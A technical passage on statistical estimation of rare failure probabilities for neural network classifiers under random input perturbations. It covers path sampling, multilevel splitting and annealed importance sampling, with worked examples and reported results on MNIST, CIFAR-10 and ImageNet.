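Direct differentiation gives the same result. The derivative of ℓ^t with respect to t is ℓ^t log ℓ, so z′(t) = ∫ log ℓ(x) ℓ(x)^t μ(x) dx, and dividing by z(t) turns ℓ^t μ into a probability density.

Since z(0) = 1, integrating from 0 to q gives log z(q), and a further division by q gives the logarithm of the q-norm:

log z(q)^(1/q) = (1/q) ∫₀^q E_t[log ℓ(x)] dt

The right-hand side is simply the average of log ℓ when t is uniform between 0 and q and x comes from the density at t. So take m evenly spaced values of t, draw one perturbation at each, average the logarithms of the losses and exponentiate:

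q-norm ≈ (ℓ(x₁) · ℓ(x₂) · … · ℓ(x_m))^(1/m)

The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses. The exponent q affects it only through the distributions the samples are drawn from.

Physicists call this method thermodynamic integration, and *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) dates it to work by Kirkwood in 1935. In physics, t is typically a temperature or a parameter that gradually turns one molecular system into another, and the integral gives the difference in free energy. Gelman and Meng introduced the name "path sampling" in *Simulating Normalizing Constants* (1998), where they generalised the method to arbitrary paths with several parameters. They began their work unaware of the physics, and they report that the statistician Yosihiko Ogata had also discovered the method independently. They stress the advantage of averaging logarithms, which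 are usually much more stable than the ratios that importance sampling averages.

### A case with a known answer

If we remove the threshold from the linear example, the function becomes ℓ(x) = exp(u·x), where y = u·x is still standard normal. Then z(q) = exp(q²/2), and the q-norm is exp(q/2), which is e⁵, or about 148, at q = 10.

Plain Monte Carlo with 2,000 draws typically gives about 14. The largest of 2,000 standard normal draws is usually near 3.4, which corresponds to a loss of about 30. Averaging over the sample and taking the tenth root divides this loss by 2000^(1/10) = 2.14, and the other 1,999 draws add only a few per cent. Again, draws from μ almost never reach the region near y = 10, which contributes most of the true average.

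Path sampling uses the density proportional to exp(ty) times the normal density, which is a normal density with its centre moved to t and its width unchanged. The average log loss at t is therefore t. Its integral from 0 to 10 is 50, and dividing by 10 gives the correct value, 5. With m = 100 exact draws, one at each value of t, the average of the logarithms has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the estimate is within roughly 10% of 148.

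Part of this accuracy comes from spacing t evenly. If the tester drew t at random, the variance of the estimated logarithm would rise from 1/m to 9.3/m. Gelman and Meng derive the best density for a random t, which is proportional to the root-mean-square of log ℓ at that t. Here it would reduce the variance to 1.8/m. They also show that this kind of path, which multiplies powers of the two end densities, is generally not the best. On the ideal path, the variance of log z would never exceed π²/m, however far apart the ends were, compared with 100/m for the even grid in our example. But the formula for the ideal path contains the unknown normalising constants, and Gelman and Meng doubt that anyone can reach that limit in practice.

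A good estimate of the q-norm can give a poor estimate of z(q). Since log z is q times the log of the norm, an error of 0.1 in the log norm becomes an error of 1.0 in log z at q = 10, or a factor of 2.7 in z. At q = 1,000, an estimate of the norm that is 1% too low makes z too small by a factor of more than 20,000. The Markov bound on the probability of a high loss, (q-norm/c)^q, shrinks by the same factor, so a tester who plugs in an estimated norm can get a "bound" far below the true probability.

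### The annealed chain

For a neural network there is no direct way to draw from the density at t, so Rice and colleagues use a Markov chain and raise t as it runs:

1. Start from a random perturbation x₀.
2. For i = 1, …, m, set tᵢ = q(i − 1)/(m − 1).
3. Starting from xᵢ₋₁, run MCMC aimed at the density ℓ(x)^tᵢ μ(x), and keep the end point as xᵢ.
4. Return the geometric mean of ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_m).

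The first density is μ, which is easy to sample. Each later run starts where the previous one stopped, so it needs only a small adjustment if neighbouring densities are similar.

When the loss has a gradient, the sampler is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves x like a particle with potential energy −t log ℓ(x) − log μ(x). For uniform noise, the second term is constant inside the allowed region, so the force on the particle is t ∇ℓ(x)/ℓ(x), which points toward higher loss. At t = 0 there is no force and the particle moves in a straight line. At t = 1,000 it behaves much like a gradient attack with some noise added. The curvature of the energy also grows in proportion to t, so the largest stable time step shrinks like 1/√t. A step that works at t = 10 may be ten times too long at t = 1,000. Rice and colleagues say the step size and the variance of the momentum need careful tuning.

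Uniform pixel noise has hard limits at −r and r, and a proposal that crosses one has probability zero. In a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, a move that shifts every value by 1% of its range stays inside the limits with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so ordinary HMC would reject nearly every proposal. Rice and colleagues instead reflect the particle off the limits. After each position update, they replace any coordinate xᵢ above r with 2r − xᵢ and any below −r with −2r − xᵢ, and reverse that coordinate's momentum. They repeat this until every coordinate is inside. With r = 0.3, a coordinate that moves from 0.25 to 0.37 ends up at 0.23 with its momentum reversed.

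The technique comes from Afshar and Domke's *Reflection, Refraction, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. They treat a sudden jump in energy like the surface of a lens. A particle with enough momentum at right angles to the surface passes through and slows down, while one with too little bounces off. A hard limit is an infinitely high jump, so every particle bounces off. Afshar and Domke prove that the acceptance rule from ordinary HMC stays valid when the boundaries are flat. They tested the reflective sampler on a function with jumps. In two dimensions, its advantage roughly offset the extra computation needed to find the boundaries. In 10 and 50 dimensions, it clearly beat both ordinary HMC and a tuned random walk.

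### Results for pixel noise

Rice and colleagues tested three kinds of network on MNIST digits, with noise of radius 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 photographs, with radius 0.03. One was trained normally, one on images with random noise, and one on attacked images. On MNIST they compared 2,000 plain draws per image with a path-sampling chain of 100 samples at 20 leapfrog steps each, and on CIFAR-10 500 draws with 50 samples at 10 steps each. Both methods used the same number of iterations, but each leapfrog step needs a gradient. If a gradient counts as two model calls, as in Tit and colleagues' accounting, path sampling needed about twice as many calls as plain sampling.

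In the table, MC stands for plain Monte Carlo and PS for path sampling. The two agreed to three decimals at q = 1, so that column gives one figure for both. The attack column gives the loss after a gradient attack of 100 steps on MNIST, or 50 steps with ten restarts on CIFAR-10.

| Data, training | q = 1 | q = 10, MC | q = 10, PS | q = 100, MC | q = 100, PS | q = 1,000, MC | q = 1,000, PS | Attack |
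|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.043 | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.251 | 1.420 | 0.268 | 4.456 | 11.649 |
| MNIST, noise | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.088 | 0.143 | 0.692 | 0.154 | 2.133 | 7.363 |
| MNIST, attacks | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.076 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.187 | 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.453 | 0.787 | 0.841 | 1.153 | 2.718 | 1.216 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.546 | 0.717 | 1.490 | 0.756 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
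| CIFAR-10, attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The plain estimates barely change between q = 100 and q = 1,000 because both are close to the largest loss in the sample. The plain estimate of 1.216 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is in effect the largest loss among 500 random perturbations, averaged over images, while path sampling gives 4.991.

The choice of estimator also changes which network looks best. On CIFAR-10, plain Monte Carlo, which uses only random draws, ranks the noise-trained network first at every q. Path sampling gives the same ranking at q = 1 and q = 10, but from q = 100 it ranks the attack-trained network first by a factor of two or more. The gradient attack gives the same order as path sampling.

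### Is a higher estimate a better one?

Rice and colleagues treat the higher of the plain Monte Carlo and path sampling estimates as the more accurate. This is partly justified because plain Monte Carlo estimates are too low on average, by Jensen's inequality, and far too low at high q. But path sampling also has errors, and some of them raise the estimate.

The estimate can be wrong because the chain lags behind its target distribution as t changes. In the example with a true norm of 148, if each MCMC run moves y only a tenth of the way towards its new centre, the chain eventually lags by about 0.9, and a typical estimate with m = 100 is about 65. Separate regions of high loss make the error worse, since a chain may stay in one and never reach another that should have more weight. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) warns of the same problem when MCMC is used to find failures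 of engineered systems, where slow movement between distant regions biases the sample.

A coarse grid of t values can make the estimate too high or too low. The slope of the curve E_t[log ℓ] equals the variance of log ℓ at t, as *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence* (2012) points out, so the curve never falls. The usual trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines. According to a correction formula in *The Controlled Thermodynamic Integral for Bayesian Model Comparison* (2014), its error on each interval is about one twelfth of the squared width times the change in variance across the interval. The estimate is too low if the variance falls as t rises, because the straight lines then run below the curve, and too high if the variance grows.

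Statisticians who use the method to compare models usually find that the curve is steepest near t = 0, and *New Estimation Approaches for the Hierarchical Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model* (2018) puts most of its grid points there. Rice and colleagues space theirs evenly, so with q = 1,000 and m = 50, the second value of t is already 20. Suppose a confidently classified image has a loss of 10⁻⁶ under random noise and about 5 at every later point. The first sample alone then multiplies the geometric mean by (10⁻⁶/5)^(1/50), or 0.73. If the loss actually reaches 5 by t = 2, the correct reduction is only about 3%.

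Exponentiation has the opposite effect, biasing the estimate upwards. If the estimated logarithm is unbiased with normal errors of standard deviation σ, its exponential is too high on average by a factor of exp(σ²/2). The excess is 0.5% in the example with 100 exact draws and 13% when σ is 0.5.

It turns out that these errors can't add up to much of an overestimate on average. Let G be the geometric mean of all the losses except the last one, and let h = q/(m − 1) be the spacing of the grid. Then

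G^q = ℓ(x₁)^h · ℓ(x₂)^h · … · ℓ(x_{m−1})^h

If the draws are independent, each factor has mean z(tᵢ + h)/z(tᵢ) by Zwanzig's formula. The product of these ratios telescopes to z(q)/z(0) = z(q). So G^q is unbiased for any grid, and by Jensen's inequality the mean of G is at most the true q-norm. The same is true for a Markov chain, however slowly it moves, as long as it starts with a draw from μ and every move preserves its target density. This is the result behind annealed importance sampling. Including the last loss adds little to the estimate, since at m = 50 a last loss twice as large as G raises it by 1.4%.

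Rice and colleagues' rule is therefore nearly right for averages over many images or runs. Both estimators tend to underestimate, so the one with the higher average is closer to the true value. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the true average q-norm at q = 1,000 is about 5 or more, and plain Monte Carlo underestimates it by a factor of at least four.

In the paper's own table, the rule doesn't always favour path sampling. For the attack-trained MNIST network at q = 10, plain Monte Carlo gives 0.051 and path sampling 0.048, so path sampling falls short by at least about 6%. A single run can also give too high an estimate. The rule is easy to abuse, because starting the chain from a successful attack or reporting the highest of several runs would raise the estimate and remove the guarantee.

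To see how far the chain lags, a tester can also run it backwards, from t = q down to 0. A slow chain then gives values that are too high. In the example, the backward run would typically give about 340 where the forward run gives 65, and a gap that wide would be a reason to change t more slowly. But the backward run has to start from a fair draw at t = q, which is the hardest draw to get for a real network.

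### The gap between the q-norm and the attack

At q = 1,000, path sampling gives 4.991 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, while the gradient attack reaches 18.142. Some of this difference may be the estimator's remaining error, but the true q-norm can also be far below the worst loss, even at such a high q.

Suppose the loss is L in a region with probability v under μ, and negligible elsewhere. Then z(q) = v L^q, and the q-norm is

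L · v^(1/q)

With L = 18.142 and q = 1,000, a norm of 4.991 corresponds to v = 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. That looks absurdly small, but probabilities in 3,072 dimensions are like that. A box that covers 66% of the allowed range in each coordinate has a probability of 0.66 multiplied by itself 3,072 times, which is about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. So the high-loss region could be quite roomy in every direction and the q-norm would still be less than a third of the worst loss. For a box of this size to bring the norm within 10% of the worst loss, q would have to be about 12,000. (The figures in the table are averages over images, so this is an illustration and not an estimate of the region's size.)

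The true norm may therefore lie anywhere from about 5 to the worst loss, and neither the attack nor the path-sampling estimate settles where.

The calculation also shows why a given q is hard to interpret. In a box-shaped region that covers a share w of each of d coordinates, the norm is L · w^(d/q), so the effect of q depends on the dimension. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model, which makes q difficult to choose. They propose a different intermediate measure, the smallest level that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, the loss exceeds this level on at most 1% of perturbations, whatever the dimension. But the measure reflects rare failures only when ρ is very small, and estimating the level then becomes a rare-event problem again.

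### Rotations, crops and other changes without a gradient

Rice and colleagues' second experiment has only a few dimensions, which makes the gap easier to interpret. They changed CIFAR-10 images by flipping them, rotating them by up to 10 degrees, scaling them by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and cropping up to 4 pixels in each direction. Their program couldn't compute gradients through these changes, so they replaced HMC with a random walk. Each proposal flips the image with probability one half and adds Gaussian steps to the angle, the scale and the crop, and the Metropolis rule accepts or rejects it. The chain takes 20 steps at each t, and the estimate uses only the last one.

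They used the first 1,000 test images and 500 samples for each estimator, and averaged three runs. For the ordinary network, the results were:

| | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.450 | 2.268 | 3.687 | 3.865 |
| Path sampling | 0.444 | 2.450 | 4.636 | 4.889 |

The highest loss the random walk reached, averaged over images, was 5.625. For the network trained on randomly transformed images, the estimates at q = 1,000 were 1.300 and 1.711, and the highest loss was 2.021.

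Path sampling comes closer to the worst case here than it did with pixel noise, but it uses about 10,000 model calls per image (20 steps at each of 500 values of t), compared with 500 for plain Monte Carlo. With 10,000 draws in so few dimensions, plain Monte Carlo might well have come as close.

The remaining gap between the estimate of 4.889 and the highest loss of 5.625 is probably estimation error this time. A region with one flip, one crop, and 1% of the range for both the angle and the scale has a probability v of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so v^(1/q) is 0.987 at q = 1,000. Unless the loss changes sharply within this region, the true norm must be within about 2% of the highest loss, but the estimate is 13% below it. The random walk's step size may be part of the cause. The published spread for the change in scale is 0.5, but the allowed range is 0.2 wide, so most proposals will fall outside it.

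At q = 1, where plain Monte Carlo has no bias, path sampling gives slightly lower estimates for both networks, 0.444 against 0.450 for one and 0.186 against 0.191 for the other. There is no reason to use path sampling to estimate an average loss.

### Training on the estimate

A geometric mean of losses is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks to minimize the estimated q-norm. They compared using 50 plain draws per image with using 25 path samples per image, each with two leapfrog steps.

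With a training target of q = 1,000, the path-trained network had a q-norm of 0.684 at q = 1,000 and a loss of 1.646 under attack, compared with 1.268 and 3.488 for the network trained on plain draws. Path sampling also did better with a target of q = 100. With a target of q = 10, it did worse even on the q = 10 norm, at 0.075 compared with 0.058 for plain draws. The networks trained on plain draws with q = 100 and q = 1,000 were almost identical, which makes sense because both objectives are close to the largest of the 50 losses.

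Ordinary training on attacks did better still at high q. The attack-trained network in the first table had a q-norm of 0.187 at q = 1,000 and an attack loss of 0.270. However, its average loss under noise was 0.039, compared with 0.024 for the network trained on path samples, so the new objective did achieve something between the two extremes. On CIFAR-10, drawing enough MCMC samples took so much computation that training was difficult, and Rice and colleagues leave open how best to do it. Robey and colleagues cite this computational burden as a second reason to prefer their own measure.

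Training on draws from a single density on the path can save computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes DALE, which follows the gradient with added noise to draw perturbations with probability proportional to their loss, the density at t = 1. The average loss under this density is E[ℓ²]/E[ℓ], so in theory the objective is only a little stricter than the average case. In practice, the sampler moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the noisy gradient's sign and omits the Metropolis step, so its draws may have considerably higher loss than the density at t = 1 implies. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, one version reached 82.1% accuracy on clean images and 51.7% under a 20-step attack, compared with 83.8% and 48.1% for standard attack training. An epoch took 421 seconds with DALE and 288 with standard attack training.

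### Path sampling for the success probability

The loss-based path can't give p directly. With the zero-one loss, z(t) drops from one to p as soon as t rises above zero, so there is no derivative to integrate.

The missing margin V avoids the problem. Differentiating log Z(β) in the same way as before gives −E_β[V], where the average is over the tempered distribution at β. Therefore

−log p = ∫₀^∞ E_β[V(x)] dβ

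The free energy of success is the area under the curve of the average missing margin. In the linear example with p = 10⁻⁶, the curve starts at 4.75, drops to 0.60 by β = 5, and then has a long tail.

The tester can stop at a moderate β and multiply the estimated Z(β) by the share of successes among the tempered draws, because that share is p/Z(β). At β = 5, multiplying the earlier table's Z of 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ by its 16% share of successes gives about one in a million. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 5,000 independent tempered draws on an even grid, compared with 10⁸ plain draws. Each independent draw may need many steps of a Markov chain, but the chain would have to be very slow to cancel this reduction.

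## Multilevel splitting: reaching rare successes threshold by threshold

Multilevel splitting sets rising thresholds for the score s and estimates p as a product of conditional probabilities, each large enough to measure with a modest number of samples. It needs no weights, unlike path sampling, which can't use a zero-one loss and so estimates p using weights based on the missing margin V.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when Kahn and Harris applied it to particle transmission and Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth applied it to the shapes of polymer molecules. Engineers use a version called subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001).

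### The product of conditional probabilities

Choose thresholds −∞ = L₀ < L₁ < … < L_K = 0. A perturbation whose score reaches L_k has also reached every lower threshold, so

P(s ≥ L_k | s ≥ L_{k−1}) = P(s ≥ L_k) / P(s ≥ L_{k−1})

Call this ratio P_k and multiply the ratios for k = 1 to K. Each numerator cancels the next denominator. The first denominator is one and the last numerator is p, which leaves

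p = P₁ · P₂ · … · P_K

Each P(s ≥ L_k) is the total mass, or partition function, of the unnormalised density 1{s(x) ≥ L_k} μ(x), so each factor P_k is a ratio of neighbouring partition functions. The free energy −log p is the sum of the terms −log P_k. If every factor is one tenth, each adds 2.3 to the free energy, and six factors give a probability of one in a million and a free energy of 13.8.

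Measuring a factor of one tenth to within 10% takes 900 independent samples. The errors of the six factors accumulate, so measuring their product to the same accuracy takes 5,400 samples per factor, or 32,400 in total, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling. But from the second factor onward, the samples must come from μ restricted to scores above a threshold, and nobody can draw those directly.

### One run on the linear example

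Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the thresholds as it goes and uses MCMC for the restricted draws. Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks as follows:

1. Draw N perturbations from μ, compute their scores and set the running estimate to one.
2. Sort the scores. Set the level L at the score that a share ρ of the perturbations reach, or at zero if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of perturbations with a score of at least L.
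4. If the running estimate is below a floor P_min, stop and report zero. Otherwise, if L is zero, stop and report the running estimate.
5. Discard the perturbations below L and draw N copies, with replacement, from the survivors.
6. Move each copy by M steps of MCMC, rejecting every proposal with a score below L. Return to step 2.

Webb and colleagues added the floor. If p is exactly zero, the level may keep rising forever without reaching zero. The running estimate never rises, so once it drops below the floor, it stays below.

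In the linear example, s = u·x − 4.753. With ρ = 0.1 and a large N, the levels come out close to these values:

| Round | u·x at the level | Level L | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −3.47 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.33 | −2.43 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.09 | −1.66 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 3.72 | −1.03 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 4.26 | −0.49 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0 | 0.000001 |

The gaps between levels shrink because the tail of the Gaussian gets steeper, and the algorithm finds this spacing without any information about u. In a real run, the sixth level may fall just short of zero, and the algorithm then runs a seventh round. Nearly every perturbation succeeds in that round, so the estimate hardly changes.

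The method uses only the order of the scores, so replacing s by s³, or by any other increasing function of s that is zero when s is zero, leaves the same survivors and the same estimate. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which makes the method attractive for language models too. *SCARCE* (2026) uses it with embeddings, the vectors that represent text in such models.

For Gaussian noise there is a convenient way to make the moves in step 6. Draw a fresh standard Gaussian vector n, choose a step size a, and propose

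x′ = (x + a n)/√(1 + a²)

This move preserves the Gaussian exactly, so the only remaining check is whether x′ still scores at least L. Suppose the level is at u·x = 3.72 and a perturbation has u·x = 4. The proposal passes 65% of the time with a = 0.3 but only 10% of the time with a = 1, though the larger a moves it further. These rates don't depend on the dimension of x. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, recommend choosing the step so that 30% to 50% of proposals pass. They also calculate that, for a fixed total number of samples, the best ρ is about 0.2 and anything from 0.1 to 0.3 does nearly as well.

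### Tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It comes with 500 properties, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of them can be violated and 328 can't. With N = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and M = 1,000, splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and reported p = 0 for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ draws missed eight of the 172, all among the rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. The two methods agreed closely wherever p was large enough for plain sampling to measure.

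These settings use ten million model calls per round of moves. At p = 10⁻⁶, the total is about half the number of calls plain sampling needs for a 10% error, so the method is useful mainly at much smaller probabilities.

In theory, a larger ρ reduces the variance. In these tests it also introduced a bias, which was worse for rarer events, and Webb and colleagues settled on 0.1. Longer MCMC chains made little difference at ρ = 0.1 but improved the estimates at 0.25 and 0.5, which suggests that the chains were the source of the bias. Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 had no visible effect.

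They then tested uniform pixel noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 steps per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many input values, needed longer chains. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with about twenty minutes for 5 × 10⁹ plain draws. On a larger network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters trained on CIFAR-100, memory limited them to N = 300. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate there and agreed with plain runs of 5 × 10⁶ draws, which took about an hour.

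That agreement covers only the larger probabilities. With 5 × 10⁶ draws, plain sampling has a 10% error at p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and becomes much less accurate below that. For rarer successes, the evidence for the estimates is that they stabilized as M increased, although the rarest successes needed the largest M.

### Splitting and certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can succeed. Wong and Kolter's method constructs a convex region containing every output these perturbations could produce. If the worst point in the region keeps the right label, the image is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains outputs that no perturbation produces. Their training method minimises the worst loss over the region.

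Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network normally for 100 epochs and then with this method for another 100, gradually raising the radius to 0.1. They ran splitting on 50 test images at several stages, with a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ on the estimated probability. Most images were already robust at radius 0.1 before the second phase began, but one was still vulnerable at that radius when training ended. The second phase improved robustness at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness started to decline after about 20 epochs.

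The certificates showed less of this. Computing them exhausted the graphics card's memory at radii 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before epoch 32.

A success found by splitting proves that an image is unsafe, so the share of images on which splitting finds nothing is an upper bound on the share that are safe. The share with certificates is a lower bound. Webb and colleagues write that lowering the floor makes the upper bound as tight as one likes, but that holds only if the chains can reach every region of successes. If the chains are stuck, lowering the floor only adds rounds.

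### A hypothesis test with two perturbations

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, test only whether p is below a tolerance p_c. They use the last-particle algorithm, a form of splitting that discards one particle (a sampled perturbation) per round. Each round, the algorithm sets the new level to the lowest score, discards the perturbation with that score, and replaces it with a copy of one of the others, moved by t MCMC steps.

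The number of rounds then has a known distribution for any network. For a perturbation x drawn from μ, let e(x) be minus the logarithm of the probability that another draw scores higher. If the score has a continuous distribution, that probability is uniform between zero and one, so e(x) is exponential with mean 1. The smallest of N such values is exponential with mean 1/N. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the distances of all N values above the new level are again exponential with mean 1 after a perfect replacement. Each round therefore raises the level's free energy by an independent exponential amount with mean 1/N. Success lies at −log p, so the number of rounds needed to reach it, not counting the last, is Poisson with mean N log(1/p).

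The test uses a number m that a Poisson variable with mean N log(1/p_c) reaches with probability at most α. The network passes if the lowest score is still below zero after m rounds. If p is above p_c, success comes sooner on average and a pass is less likely than at p = p_c, so such a network wrongly passes with probability at most α. With N = 2, p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, m is 64. Lowering p_c to 10⁻³⁰ raises m only to 167. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a success to establish even the 10⁻¹⁰ bound with the same confidence.

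Given perfect replacements, this guarantee is exact even with N = 2 perturbations. A small N does reduce the test's power. At p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, a network needs p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ for an even chance of passing with N = 2, compared with about 10⁻¹¹ with N = 20. A network with p = 0 always passes.

Each round uses t model calls, so the test needs at most about m·t calls. Tit and colleagues put the saving over Webb and colleagues' procedure at four orders of magnitude. They compare typical settings of N = 2 and t = 50 with a thousand samples moved a thousand steps each. The saving is about 4,000-fold after allowing for the smaller progress per round, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller settings. With so few samples, the procedure gives a verdict but no usable estimate. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, gives the relative variance of the last-particle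 estimate as p^(−1/N) − 1. At p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 2, the standard deviation is 32 times p, and reducing it to 10% of p takes about 1,400 perturbations.

The test runs on large networks. On 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and noise of radius 0.02, 81% passed, and the test averaged 1,537 model calls and 34 seconds per image. At radius 0.06, 59% passed. The average fell to 1,160 calls because the test stops as soon as it reaches success.

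On MNIST, Tit and colleagues compared the test with DeepPoly, a fast method that gives certificates but may fail to certify a safe image. They used p_c = 10⁻³⁵:

| Noise radius | Certified by DeepPoly | Passed the test | DeepPoly, seconds | Test, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.69 | 1.04 |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.92 | 1.03 |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.84 | 0.96 |

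At radius 0.1, the share of images with no successful perturbation could be anywhere from 22% to 85%.

A comparison on aircraft collision avoidance is more informative because an exact verifier gave the correct answer for 219 of the 225 combinations of network and safety property. The test agreed with the verifier on 210 of these and wrongly passed the other nine, even with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵⁰. Ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

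Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to p_c not being low enough. But these networks have only five inputs, and a box-shaped region with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ would span 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that the chains missed a larger region, although the counterexamples could also lie on a surface with no volume. With N = 2, the replacement is always a copy of the only other perturbation, so from the first round onward both descend from a single draw and can find a separate region only by moving to it.

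### Bias, slow chains and tied scores

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any N and any number of discards per round, provided that every replacement is an independent, exact draw from μ above the level and that the score has a continuous distribution.

Walter notes that setting each level at an estimated quantile and counting the factor as exactly ρ gives a biased estimate. If m perturbations reach the level, including the one that set it, using m/N as the factor, as Webb and colleagues' rule does, makes the final estimate too high on average by a factor of m/(m − 1) per round. With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the excess is a harmless 0.1% per round. With the 300 samples of the DenseNet test, it is 3.4% per round, or 18% over the five adaptive rounds that lead to 10⁻⁶. Using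 (m − 1)/N removes the bias. OpenTURNS's *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for an open-source reliability library, lists bias and sensitivity to the MCMC settings among the drawbacks of subset simulation.

MCMC replacements violate the first condition, since each one starts from a copy of a survivor and remains correlated with it. Zuev and colleagues ran subset simulation on a linear problem in 1,000 dimensions with p = 10⁻³ and 1,000 samples per level. One run gave 1.057 × 10⁻³, but over 50 runs the relative standard deviation was 28%, compared with the 16% that independent samples would give. The correlation almost tripled the variance, so an error bar that ignores it is too narrow.

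Longer chains reduce this problem. Tit and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the proposals, the distribution of their levels approaches the ideal one exponentially fast as t grows. The result doesn't establish how large t must be for a particular network.

Separate failure regions can cause much larger errors. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the chains can get trapped in one part of the space, and they choose intermediate regions that keep samples in several directions. Chains could get trapped in the linear example if it had a second direction in which the score climbed quickly, reaching −1 at a distance of 2, but then levelled off below −0.5. At level −1, only about 0.4% of the perturbations would lie in the direction that leads to success. A population of 10,000 would contain about 38 of these. A population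 of 300 would contain about one, and roughly a third of such populations would contain none. In those runs, the chains would climb towards −0.5 until the estimate fell below the floor, and the run would report zero.

When a simulation unfolds over time, such as a flight through random gusts, the algorithm can replace a discarded run without MCMC. It copies a surviving run up to the point where it reaches the level, then simulates the rest afresh. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that this version is unbiased for any score function, provided it handles ties properly. A poor score function can still make the variance so large that, with too few runs, estimates based on different score functions appear to contradict each other. The proof doesn't apply to a single change to a photograph, which has no time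 course to restart.

Flat regions of the score violate the continuity condition. In the extreme case, suppose the score is −1 for every failure and 0 for every success. The first level is then −1, every perturbation survives, and the running estimate stays at one. Webb and colleagues' loop would continue until enough chains happened to reach a success, and the floor would never stop it. If the algorithm instead discards everything at or below the level, it has no survivors and reports zero. Splitting can therefore estimate the average of a zero-one loss only with a graded score.

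Milder ties occur in practice. A score computed from class probabilities in single precision rounds to −1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17; computing it from the logits avoids this. Changes to text and other discrete inputs can also produce many equal scores. Walter derives estimators that stay unbiased with ties, including one that breaks them by attaching a random number to each sample. These estimators remove the bias, but the chains still wander at random across a flat region because no perturbation there scores closer to success than any other.

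Both groups suggest using gradients to speed up the chains. A hard threshold has no slope to guide them, so Tit and colleagues later replaced the thresholds with the smooth weight exp(−βV).

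## Annealed importance sampling and sequential Monte Carlo

The smooth weight exp(−βV), where V is the missing margin, replaces the hard thresholds of multilevel splitting. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) can then use the gradient of the score, which pushes samples harder towards success as β grows. However, the tester has to choose a series of inverse temperatures β instead of thresholds, and also keep track of weights.

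### A product of ratios

Take two inverse temperatures, β and a larger one β′. Zwanzig's formula gives the ratio of their partition functions as an average over the tempered distribution at β:

Z(β′)/Z(β) = E_β[exp(−(β′ − β)V(x))]

Now choose a series 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = ∞. Since Z(0) = 1 and Z(∞) = p, the ratios multiply to the success probability:

p = Z(β₁)/Z(β₀) · Z(β₂)/Z(β₁) · … · Z(β_K)/Z(β_{K−1})

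As in path sampling, the last factor is the share of successes among draws at β_{K−1}.

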